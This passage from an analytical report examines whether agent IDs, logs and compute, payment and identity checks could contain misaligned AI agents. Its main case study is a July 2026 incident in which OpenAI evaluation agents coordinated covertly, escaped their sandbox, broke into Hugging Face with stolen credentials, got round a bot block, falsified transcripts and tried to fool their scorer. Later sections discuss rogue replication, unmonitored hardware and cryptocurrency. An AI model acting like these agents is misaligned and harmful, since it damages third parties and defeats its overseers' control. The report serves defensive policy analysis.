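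Requiring IDs for several kinds of service makes evasion much harder. If the agent needs three kinds, with 20 suppliers of each, its chance of getting all three falls to about 26% at the lower standard and 0.6% at the higher one. These figures assume that suppliers' checks fail independently, but real ones would not. Suppliers that use the same faulty software would fail together, and a supplier that never checks IDs will serve the agent every time, however careful the other 19 are.

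A lax supplier matters less when the agent needs one particular counterparty. To empty a pensioner's account, it has to get past the pensioner's own bank, and a careless bank elsewhere doesn't help. Refusal should therefore protect specific targets better than it keeps an agent from getting something many companies sell.

*How to Count AIs* says that enforcement will eventually need international coordination, and suggests that rules in the largest markets could encourage other countries to follow. Strict rules can also drive agents elsewhere, as Hadfield and colleagues warn about payments.

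Governments have so far proposed much less than a general duty to refuse unidentified agents. In September, two US representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Estonia has drafted a plan for an "agent code" that would let authorities check whom an agent is acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government has limited the first stage to one agent per person and left companies out, but that experts still warned the plan could create security risks and miss its goals.

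Stricter checks would also reduce people's anonymity. *How to Count AIs* says its rules would put no new burden on people acting for themselves, but services that can't tell people from agents will have to check everyone. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, endanger people's safety and make them less willing to express new ideas. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that criminals could steal a database linking IDs to users, or a government could demand it. Lee and Becker concede that the kind of trust Cloudflare is building may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

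Ball's compromise would protect anonymous speech but end anonymity for a few dangerous purchases, such as large-scale cloud computing and synthetic DNA. A social media site could ask for proof that a user is a person without learning which person. This would spare people most of the burden and put the strictest checks on the purchases an escaped agent most needs to make. A misaligned agent could still post and try to persuade people on any site that did not ask for the proof.

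## What identity and logs did in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. Both companies kept logs, but as far as their accounts show, the agents carried no agent IDs and Hugging Face did not ask for any. The intrusion therefore gives some evidence of how useful ordinary logs are against misaligned agents, and of what agent IDs might have added.

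### A test with the safeguards reduced

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software through a given flaw. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that it had reduced safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another.

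About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, through an internal server that supplied them with software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. According to the researchers, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

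The agents were trying to score well on their tasks. OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of what each agent had done and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

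An agent in ordinary use would probably be less prone to any of this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to under 1% of its original level when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get.

### From the first alerts to the announcement

OpenAI had warnings for several weeks before the intrusion. Dates up to 13 July and from 17 July on come from OpenAI's technical report unless another source is named.

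- 26 May: Agents reached the internet through the internal server during training. At around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and going online against the rules.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
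- 4 to 7 July: The agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- 8 to 10 July: Agents set up a new message board and got online again. One of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials lying exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others.
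- 11 to 13 July: The agents used exposed credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, the units that process its datasets. They also took four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had logged more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model was behind it. It had revoked the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.
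- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, working from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference.
- 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the internal server at 12:03 UTC. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They did not yet connect it to Hugging Face.
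- 20 July: The two companies compared what they had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

### How the records matched

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of that company's users, whose credential had leaked. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them.

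A credential is usually a long random string, so two companies are unlikely to find the same one by chance. It could still have leaked to two unrelated attackers, and on this evidence alone OpenAI considered a connection only possible. Hugging Face then reported two further matches from its investigation, the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same account at Organization 1. A second attacker with the same stolen credentials would be unlikely to use OpenAI's server too.

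Together, the three clues identified a company, but none was an agent ID. Only OpenAI's transcripts could connect the attack to individual agents, and they were good enough to do so. METR drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its set of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Some of Hugging Face's evidence came from logs on an outside computer that the attacking agents had used. According to the company's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from these logs and matched many of them with Hugging Face's own logs. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the material, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards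 blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they describe different records. The falsified passages did not prevent the match on 20 July, which relied on stored files and Hugging Face's own evidence.

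To read the transcripts, METR's researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no specific case of it lying, but found that it tended to favor the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### What failed

The earliest failure was a misjudgement by OpenAI's staff. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, they knew that agents in an evaluation were behaving in ways nobody had intended, and they knew which evaluation it was. A week later they knew that the server had been compromised at administrator level. The July attack came from runs that began on 7 July, so it would probably not have happened if they had kept the tests switched off until they understood the message board. OpenAI admits that the people in charge of incident response did not understand at the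 time what the messages between agents meant.

Part of the explanation may be that the staff were looking for a different kind of problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as misalignment. Its security team closed the server vulnerability it found, as security teams normally do. But the agents still had impossible tasks and a lot of time, and they tended to look for ways around obstacles, so they found another vulnerability within days.

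Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also blames the monitoring, which did not alert the researchers running the test that their agents were attacking another company. OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning to training and evaluations. It claims that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

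Credentials failed to identify the agents in two ways. Outside OpenAI, the agents used other people's credentials, so their requests appeared to come from those people. Inside OpenAI, many of the agents shared one credential for the internal server until early July, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

Hugging Face also had no way to reach the developer, because it did not know which AI company to call. It had to consider that the attacker might be using an open-weight model with no company behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch by 17 July, but each assumed the other was not involved, and they did not compare evidence for another three days.

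The agents themselves were the remaining safeguard, but they did not help much. Alan Chan had argued that IDs can work against bad agents because other agents can refuse to deal with them. In this intrusion, the agents knew one another by name and often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most joined in. METR found one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Its search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

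Other parts of the defense worked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself by using AI to search its security data for unusual patterns, and it cut off the agents' access by revoking the credentials. Its new alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which is sensible because the intrusion ran through a weekend. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. Once the two companies were discussing the same credentials, they found the connection in less than a day.

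### What agent IDs would have changed

If each agent inside OpenAI had used its own ID instead of a shared credential, responders could have seen directly which agents had taken over the server and suspended only those while the rest of the evaluation continued. This might have made a difference on 27 June, because people are more willing to stop a few agents than a whole experiment. But the responders already knew where the activity came from and decided to let it continue, so more precise information might not have changed their decision.

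OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Willison notes that their new route did not require a login. Individual IDs would have helped then only if the server had denied access by default.

IDs would not have kept the agents off the internet, because the agents got there through a previously unknown flaw in the server, which IDs would not have fixed. The agents' requests also went out through OpenAI's server, so an outside company would have seen the server's name instead of each agent's internal ID.

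The best opportunity for an ID check came when the agents reached Hugging Face. The break-in began with a dataset that they uploaded using somebody else's credential. If Hugging Face had required an agent ID for every automated upload, the agents would also have had to steal an ID or pass for a person, because OpenAI would have had no reason to give external IDs to agents that it meant to keep offline.

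Hugging Face did have a crude check of this kind. METR reports that on 10 July it rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The agents began looking for ways around the block, and by the next morning others had succeeded. An ID requirement would have been harder to get around than a guess based on an address. It would also have burdened the many legitimate users who rely on scripts, since each of them would have needed an ID.

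Once inside, the agents collected credentials from Hugging Face's systems and from then on used identities that the company had issued and trusted. Checks on outside agents would have come too late, and Hugging Face had to rely on noticing that its systems were behaving strangely.

IDs would probably have saved the most time after the attack. If even a few of the 17,600 recorded actions had carried an ID traceable to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called the company on 13 July instead of finding out on 20 July. The server's name might have served the same purpose, but it is unclear when Hugging Face noticed it or whether an outsider would have understood it.

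Those seven days mattered mostly to OpenAI, because the damage at Hugging Face was done by 13 July. On 19 July, agents in another evaluation found material that the earlier agents had left behind, used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI, and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. A phone call on 13 July, or even on 16 July, would very likely have led OpenAI to stop its tests before 19 July.

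A much simpler measure could have led to that call. If AI developers had set up a shared contact point for victims, Hugging Face could have sent it a list of the stolen credentials in scrambled form, and each developer could have searched its own records for a match. OpenAI had these credentials in its records from 11 July, when agents posted them to the message board. No agent would have needed an ID for this, though developers would have had to run the search and answer honestly.

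The agents also used IDs of their own. On 13 July, one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The signatures let the agents trust one another's instructions during the attack. A signature could prove that two messages had the same author, but it did not help identify a responsible person, because nothing linked the key to one.

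### What sceptics and defenders can each claim

The agents never had to defeat an ID system. They used the identities of real people and moved faster than anybody's checks, and their developer didn't learn what they had done until a week after it was over. The case was also unusually easy to investigate, because the agents were pursuing a test score and had no plan to stay hidden afterwards. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The agents left their messages, files and stolen credentials where investigators could find them. An agent that wanted to stay undiscovered for months would have good reason to leave less behind, so the match on 20 July is weak evidence of how investigators would fare against one.

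Defenders can reply that two companies traced a new kind of attack within eight days of stopping it, using records that nobody had designed for the purpose. The agents were capable enough to break into a well-defended company, yet they left a long trail in systems that belonged to others. *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, a commentary from the analyst firm Constellation Research, concludes that companies see too little of what agents do. On this view, the remedy is to give each agent an identity and a log, as NIST's tenets already call for, and to have somebody act on the alerts.

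The defenders' reading fits this incident better, because most of what went wrong was ordinary and fixable. But these agents still ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI was able to halt all use of the research model by 25 July. It could not have halted a copy running elsewhere.

Attributing the intrusion to a company has at least allowed others to hold that company to account. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They object to calling the agents "rogue", because an investigation that focuses on the models' behaviour may overlook the decisions of the managers who set up the test. An agent's log can show what the agent did on 27 June, but it would not tell investigators who decided that the run could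 continue, what they had been told, or whether anybody disagreed.

OpenAI holds most of the logs, which makes access to them a further difficulty. In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to share the agents' complete records with independent researchers (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI let METR's team read the transcripts on its premises. With METR's agreement, OpenAI set the dates and questions the team would cover, and it kept the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR considers this an excellent precedent and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and without its consent Hugging Face would have needed a court order to obtain the transcripts.

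## Whether an agent can avoid monitored compute and model providers

Every step of an agent's reasoning runs on chips that somebody owns, powers and pays for. An agent might manage for a while without a bank account, or deal only with sellers that don't check identity, but it stops as soon as its model stops running. Defenders of IDs and logs therefore see computing as the hardest chokepoint to avoid. Dean Ball argues in his Hyperdimensional essay that the cost of running large models is the only built-in limit on how far agents can copy themselves. Most other software costs almost nothing to run one more time.

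This chokepoint consists of compute providers, which rent out chips, and model providers, which run a model on chips and sell its answers. An agent that buys answers has no copy of the model, so it must send a request over the internet for each step and wait for the reply.

### How much a provider can see

Bollinger and colleagues call access to model providers "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available". A system near the frontier needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and some designs need 72 or more. Few companies run such systems on a large scale, so an agent that relies on a frontier model has to send its reasoning to one of them. Monitoring connections to those companies' addresses might therefore reveal an agent where there should not be one.

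The evidence for this is thin. The study's chapter on infrastructure draws on only 4 of its 14 interviews, and the phrase "most reliable" came from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director. A security engineer was more pessimistic about attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically, saying "we never really succeeded at that". The study also acknowledges that traffic volume is a weak signal on its own, because many ordinary developers' programs contact the same companies all day.

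Bollinger and colleagues asked what an outsider could detect. A provider can see much more, including the account, the payments and usually the text of each request. But a provider that doesn't check this information can still miss an attack, as OpenAI missed the one on Hugging Face a month later. An outsider watching for traffic to model providers would have missed that attack too, because the agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's own computers.

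### Four ways to deploy an agent

What an agent leaves visible depends on where its reasoning happens and where its actions happen. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

A company can run an agent for its own use in a cloud environment it controls and pay a provider for access to the model. This leaves detailed records, because the provider logs each request and the company's systems log each use of a tool. An outsider sees almost nothing unless somebody leaves a file or dashboard exposed by mistake. Some providers let business customers turn off the logging of requests and answers, so the provider's records can also have gaps. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a stricter policy for that model, under which Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

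An agent can also be built into a commercial product, such as an accounting package. The vendor runs the agent, which may serve hundreds of client companies. Each client gets a report of what the agent did for it, but only the vendor can compare what it did across clients. If the agent took slightly too much data from each of 300 companies, each might dismiss it as a glitch. Clients can do little except check the vendor's security before they buy.

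In a hybrid deployment, the agent acts on the user's machine but gets its reasoning from a provider. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can work this way. Someone in the right position on the network can in principle see the connections to the provider, and this is where the outside monitoring that the study recommends would work best. However, the full record is split, because the provider receives the requests while the files and screenshots may stay with the user. Software deep in the operating system can record the agent's actions in a form the agent would struggle to alter, but only someone with access to the machine can read that record.

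In the last arrangement, which is fully local, the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs everything on hardware he controls. No provider keeps a log or sends a bill, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that almost no traces are visible from outside. One of their interviewees said that a local agent's activity looks the same as a person's on the same computer. The remaining traces come from what the agent does to other people, such as sending them messages or changing public software.

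### The bill for 100 copies

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. Tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure text. A hundred copies running for 30 days would produce 15 billion tokens and cost about $225,000. The actual bill would be higher because providers also charge for the text an agent reads.

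A cheaper model would cut the cost. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations. At that price, running 100 copies continuously for 30 days would cost $72,000. A small business could afford either sum, but how an agent could raise the money is a separate problem.

If all 100 copies used one account at the more expensive provider, the account would show charges of about $7,500 a day, a payment method, the time of every request and probably its contents. A software company could easily spend that much, so the amount alone would not be suspicious. A new account with no apparent business behind it would be more suspicious. If the copies instead ran an open-weight model on rented chips, the compute provider would bill for machines and hours and would have no transcript of the agents' reasoning.

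Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent would pay for its computing. It might use somebody else's computing capacity, but the owner would be billed and would have good reason to query an extra $7,500 a day. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case in which agents that a company thinks it has shut down keep running and using its resources. The company's monthly bill might be the first sign of them, if somebody reads it and the amount is large enough to stand out.

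### Running without a provider

The chokepoint argument is weakest on how much hardware an agent needs. Eight GPUs fit in one server, and a university department or a small company can buy a machine that runs a few copies of a model. An agent doing this would not need the kind of data centre used to serve millions of customers.

Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees were sceptical about local agents, but they mostly had consumer hardware in mind. One called the models that run on computers costing less than $5,000 "really not that smart". He added that the price of memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which makes private hardware less attractive. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are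 relatively small. These views are compatible because much hardware is more powerful than a home computer and much smaller than a commercial data centre. Another interviewee suggested using satellite images, which can reveal a huge data centre under construction but not a server in a rented office.

Besides compute, a local agent needs a model, and it can use an open-weight one. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which helps defenders for a while. If the best closed model is too weak to survive outside its developer's control, the open ones probably are too. But once a closed model is strong enough, defenders may have only months before anyone can download a similar one.

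Many people already download models without their original safeguards. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of such models on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. This shows that people who have a model's weights can remove the provider's safeguards. The figures measure misuse, in which a model obeys harmful instructions, and are not evidence that the models have harmful aims of their own.

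A misaligned agent that began on a closed model could take its notes and instructions to an open-weight one, but the new model might not pursue the same aims, because those probably come at least partly from the original model's weights. To be sure of keeping its aims, the agent would need those original weights, which their developer has strong reasons to guard.

An agent without private hardware could still look for a compute provider that doesn't check its customers, and it needs only one. Ball expects groups of agents to spread across dozens of cloud providers, so that no single provider could remove more than a few of them.

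### Who can switch the agent off

Whether anyone can stop an agent depends mainly on who controls the hardware that holds its weights. If the agent uses a model provider's service, the provider can stop every copy that shares an account by closing that account. The agent's software may remain on many machines, but it can do very little without a model to call. If the weights are on a rented server, the compute provider can turn off the server. If they are on private hardware, somebody has to find the machine and get its owner's cooperation or a court order.

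The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement compute, so OpenAI could still have shut them down. A "sovereign agent", as Ball calls it, has no single point at which it can be shut down. Such an agent may obey the law, but nobody can count on stopping it if it proves dangerous.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and her co-authors on the Qu paper divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and the agent is trivial to shut down. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or account, so closing that host or account will disable it however much money it has. At the third, it can start copies of itself elsewhere and keep running if it loses any one of them. At the fourth, it can also change its methods when platforms try to stop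 it. Cutting off an agent's access through its providers is therefore very effective at the first two levels and much less certain to work at the other two.

Even at the third level, provider checks can matter a great deal. Suppose that a copy lasts 20 days on average before somebody shuts it down, and that it starts a new copy every 10 days. Each copy then leaves two successors on average, so the population doubles each generation. Now suppose that customer checks stop half of the new copies from starting, and that better reporting cuts the average life of a copy to 15 days. Each copy then leaves only 0.75 successors on average, so the population dies out even though the checks miss half of the attempts.

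This calculation works only if all copies face similar checks. One copy on undiscovered private hardware could restart the whole population, so shutting down every copy is much harder than keeping their number small. A large population is also easier to detect because it needs more chips and more money. At $75 a day each, 100,000 copies would cost $7.5 million a day, and very few customers could spend that much without a provider wanting to know who they were.

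METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, which later work has built on, describes agents that acquire computing, copy their weights and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Even if an AI could replicate reliably, monitoring requests to providers and shutting down servers would still remove the copies that depend on rented hardware, and could keep the population from growing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR's analysis, therefore goes too far in claiming that these measures would become ineffective.

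*The Closing Window* makes the narrower claim that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous agent with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult once someone had released it. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, and trying to shut down the global internet. Both would do enormous damage, so a government might hesitate to use them even against a serious threat. *The Closing Window* says the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if they have reached only a limited group. The best time to act is therefore before a copy leaves its developer, or very soon afterwards.

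After that, responsibility also becomes unclear. Reid and colleagues place rogue replication at the edge of what deploying organisations can govern, because no party has the authority to shut down every copy on the open internet. The surviving copies' actions may still be attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, even if it can no longer stop them.

### Checking who rents the chips

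The usual proposal for strengthening the chokepoint is know-your-customer checks, which banks have long carried out. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require companies that rent out computing to run these checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) covered a wider set of tasks for these companies, including verifying customers' identities, classifying the work customers run and accounting for the computing they use.

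Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with the development of frontier models, which takes huge numbers of chips. They wanted a threshold high enough to exempt customers doing other work. That was sensible for their purpose, but a misaligned agent that only wants to run an existing model could stay far below it.

The same problem affects the remote-access rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 19 November 2026. The department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for covered chips if a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give companies based in China and certain other countries access to computing above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI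 Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and eight H100s would provide about 1% of that.

The rule also screens customers by country, which would not reveal whether a customer is an AI agent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted countries. An agent using an ordinary European company's account would raise no concern. A self-sovereign agent has no headquarters or parent company, so it might have trouble answering, but only if the data centre insisted on an answer and checked it.

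BIS's method of enforcement could be more useful to defenders of agent IDs than its threshold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A data centre that needs American chips therefore has a commercial reason to know its customers, even if local law doesn't require it. A government could use the same pressure to make data centres ask for agent IDs. This pressure would have no effect on a data centre that already had all the chips it wanted and was willing to break the rules.

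A separate proposal from the same department would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes. This comes closer to making the chokepoint work, because an agent renting even a single server would have to give somebody's name. But it would burden many small customers, such as students and start-ups, and a provider could not tell from the name on an account that an agent was using it.

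### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A provider that cannot tell its users apart may have to turn off a model for everyone in order to block some of them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed, because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

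The chokepoint worked as an off-switch but failed as a way to exclude particular users. One letter to one company was enough to take down a model that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Biometric Update observes that the order was targeted but became a blanket shutdown because of a gap in identity checks.

An order against agents would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a government told model providers to cut off every agent that had no responsible owner. A provider that had never checked who owned its customers' agents would have to stop serving all of them, including those that hospitals and banks rely on, or ignore the order. The disruption from cutting off every agent would also make officials slower to give the order.

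Checking the account holder may not be enough, because the account holder is often a business that gives others access to the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the restrictions could cover requests from internal tools and autonomous agents, as well as from people who log in directly. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed to know who was behind each request, and its business customers would have had to find this out and report it.

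Access to Mythos 5 suggests how knowing customers better can help. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a small number of trusted partners. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models. The government may have had other reasons for treating the two models differently, but a short list of known organisations is much easier to approve than an anonymous public.

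The order also applied to only one company's models. A demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw had helped prompt the order, and Anthropic found in tests that several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. An agent that needed only this ability could have used one of those models throughout the 18 days.

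## Whether an agent can get money, accounts and credentials without being identified

An agent may not need much money to rent computing power. At the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues cite, running one copy costs about $720 a month. But the agent still has to earn or steal the money, keep it somewhere and pay a supplier, which usually involves banks or payment companies. These companies have been checking their customers for much longer than cloud companies have, so there is more evidence about how well their checks work, though most of it concerns human offenders.

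### What a payment provider checks, and when

A bank makes its main identity check when a customer opens an account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets the international standard. *Horizon Scan*, FATF's 2025 paper on AI and deepfakes, explains that banks must identify customers using reliable documents or data from independent sources. An agent has no such documents, so it can use an account only if a person or company opens one for it or if it passes for somebody else.

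Each payment brings further checks. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa to the customer's bank, which approves or refuses it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of how sellers of counterfeit goods got paid, describes what the customer's bank can consider, including the shop's country and type of business, the amount, and whether the customer has the money.

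A provider can also act later. According to FATF, the warning signs that national authorities look for include rapid payments to newly opened accounts and withdrawals straight after a deposit. A bank that notices these can question the customer or limit, freeze or close the account. A cardholder can dispute a payment months afterwards, and if the shop has disappeared, the shop's bank has to cover the refund. McCoy and colleagues report that providers therefore commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If an agent sold $10,000 of services a month with a 180-day hold, after six months the provider would be holding about $6,000 of its money, and could keep all of it after a complaint. An agent would therefore probably find it harder to take card payments than to make them.

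### Limits and freezes for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want extra controls because an agent might accumulate money faster than regulators can respond. They point out that the new payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how an agent pays and don't limit how much it accumulates. They suggest thorough compliance checks before an agent may transact, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and agreed procedures for freezing accounts known to be linked to rogue agents.

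They don't propose any figures, but the effect of a spending cap, for example, would depend on its size and on whether agents share it. Suppose an agent without a verified principal could spend no more than $50 a day. It could not pay for its own computing if that cost $75 a day, as Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a very active agent. If computing cost $24 a day, it could run itself and one copy. If each agent had its own cap, 100 agents working together could spend $5,000 a day. To prevent this, providers would have to apply one cap to the combined spending of a principal's agents, which requires knowing who the principal is.

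A freeze works only on money that is still in the account. In one case that FATF describes, criminals used deepfakes of senior executives in a video conference to trick a finance chief into transferring $25 million. The authorities froze part of it. An agent could pass money on within seconds, so banks might have to delay large payments from agents' accounts to leave time for a freeze. The delay would inconvenience honest users, but less than refusing their agents altogether.

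### Cryptocurrency as a way out

Hadfield and colleagues worry that an agent shut out of ordinary banking would turn to cryptocurrency, which they consider particularly dangerous. It has no significant barrier to entry, no built-in way to identify users, little oversight and no way to reverse a payment. An agent could earn coins in the informal economy and store them in hidden wallets.

Customer identity checks don't cover every payment. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes unhosted wallets, whose users alone control the keys. When two people with such wallets pay each other directly, no business that is required to check its customers' identities is involved.

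However, some cryptocurrencies are easier to control than others. Stablecoins aim to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Starr (2026), citing data in the FATF report, writes that they accounted for 84% of illicit transactions in virtual assets in 2025. They would also suit an agent with bills in dollars. But the dominant stablecoins have a central issuer, and FATF reports that several jurisdictions require issuers to build in controls such as the power to freeze coins or block a wallet. An agent that kept its savings in such a coin would again depend on a company. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, but its price is much less stable.

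Most cryptocurrencies also leave a public record of every transfer. FATF (2025) mentions a US case in which investigators used this record to trace more than $400 million in illicit transactions, and the court accepted the analysis as evidence. The record shows wallets rather than names, so investigators still need someone who can link the two. An exchange that converts coins into dollars often can, but an agent might never use one if it could pay a cloud company directly in coins. FATF found cases of offenders buying prohibited goods with stablecoins without cashing out, but says data on how common this is remain limited. If agents do the same, the cloud company has to do the identity check.

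Hadfield and colleagues think extending customer checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to apply uniformly. As a starting point, they suggest that AI companies train their agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it.

Training agents to ask before taking steps such as opening a wallet would be cheap, and it might stop an agent that is merely overzealous, such as one that is told to fund a project and opens a wallet because it seems convenient. But training that failed to give an agent the right goals may also have failed to give it this habit, and people who download an open-weight model can train the habit out. The habit is therefore a poor safeguard against a capable misaligned agent, where it would matter most.

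### What identity systems can establish about authority

The World Bank, which advises governments on digital identity and payment systems, prefers safeguards outside the agent. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that, at a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, stated the principle that the AI never polices itself.

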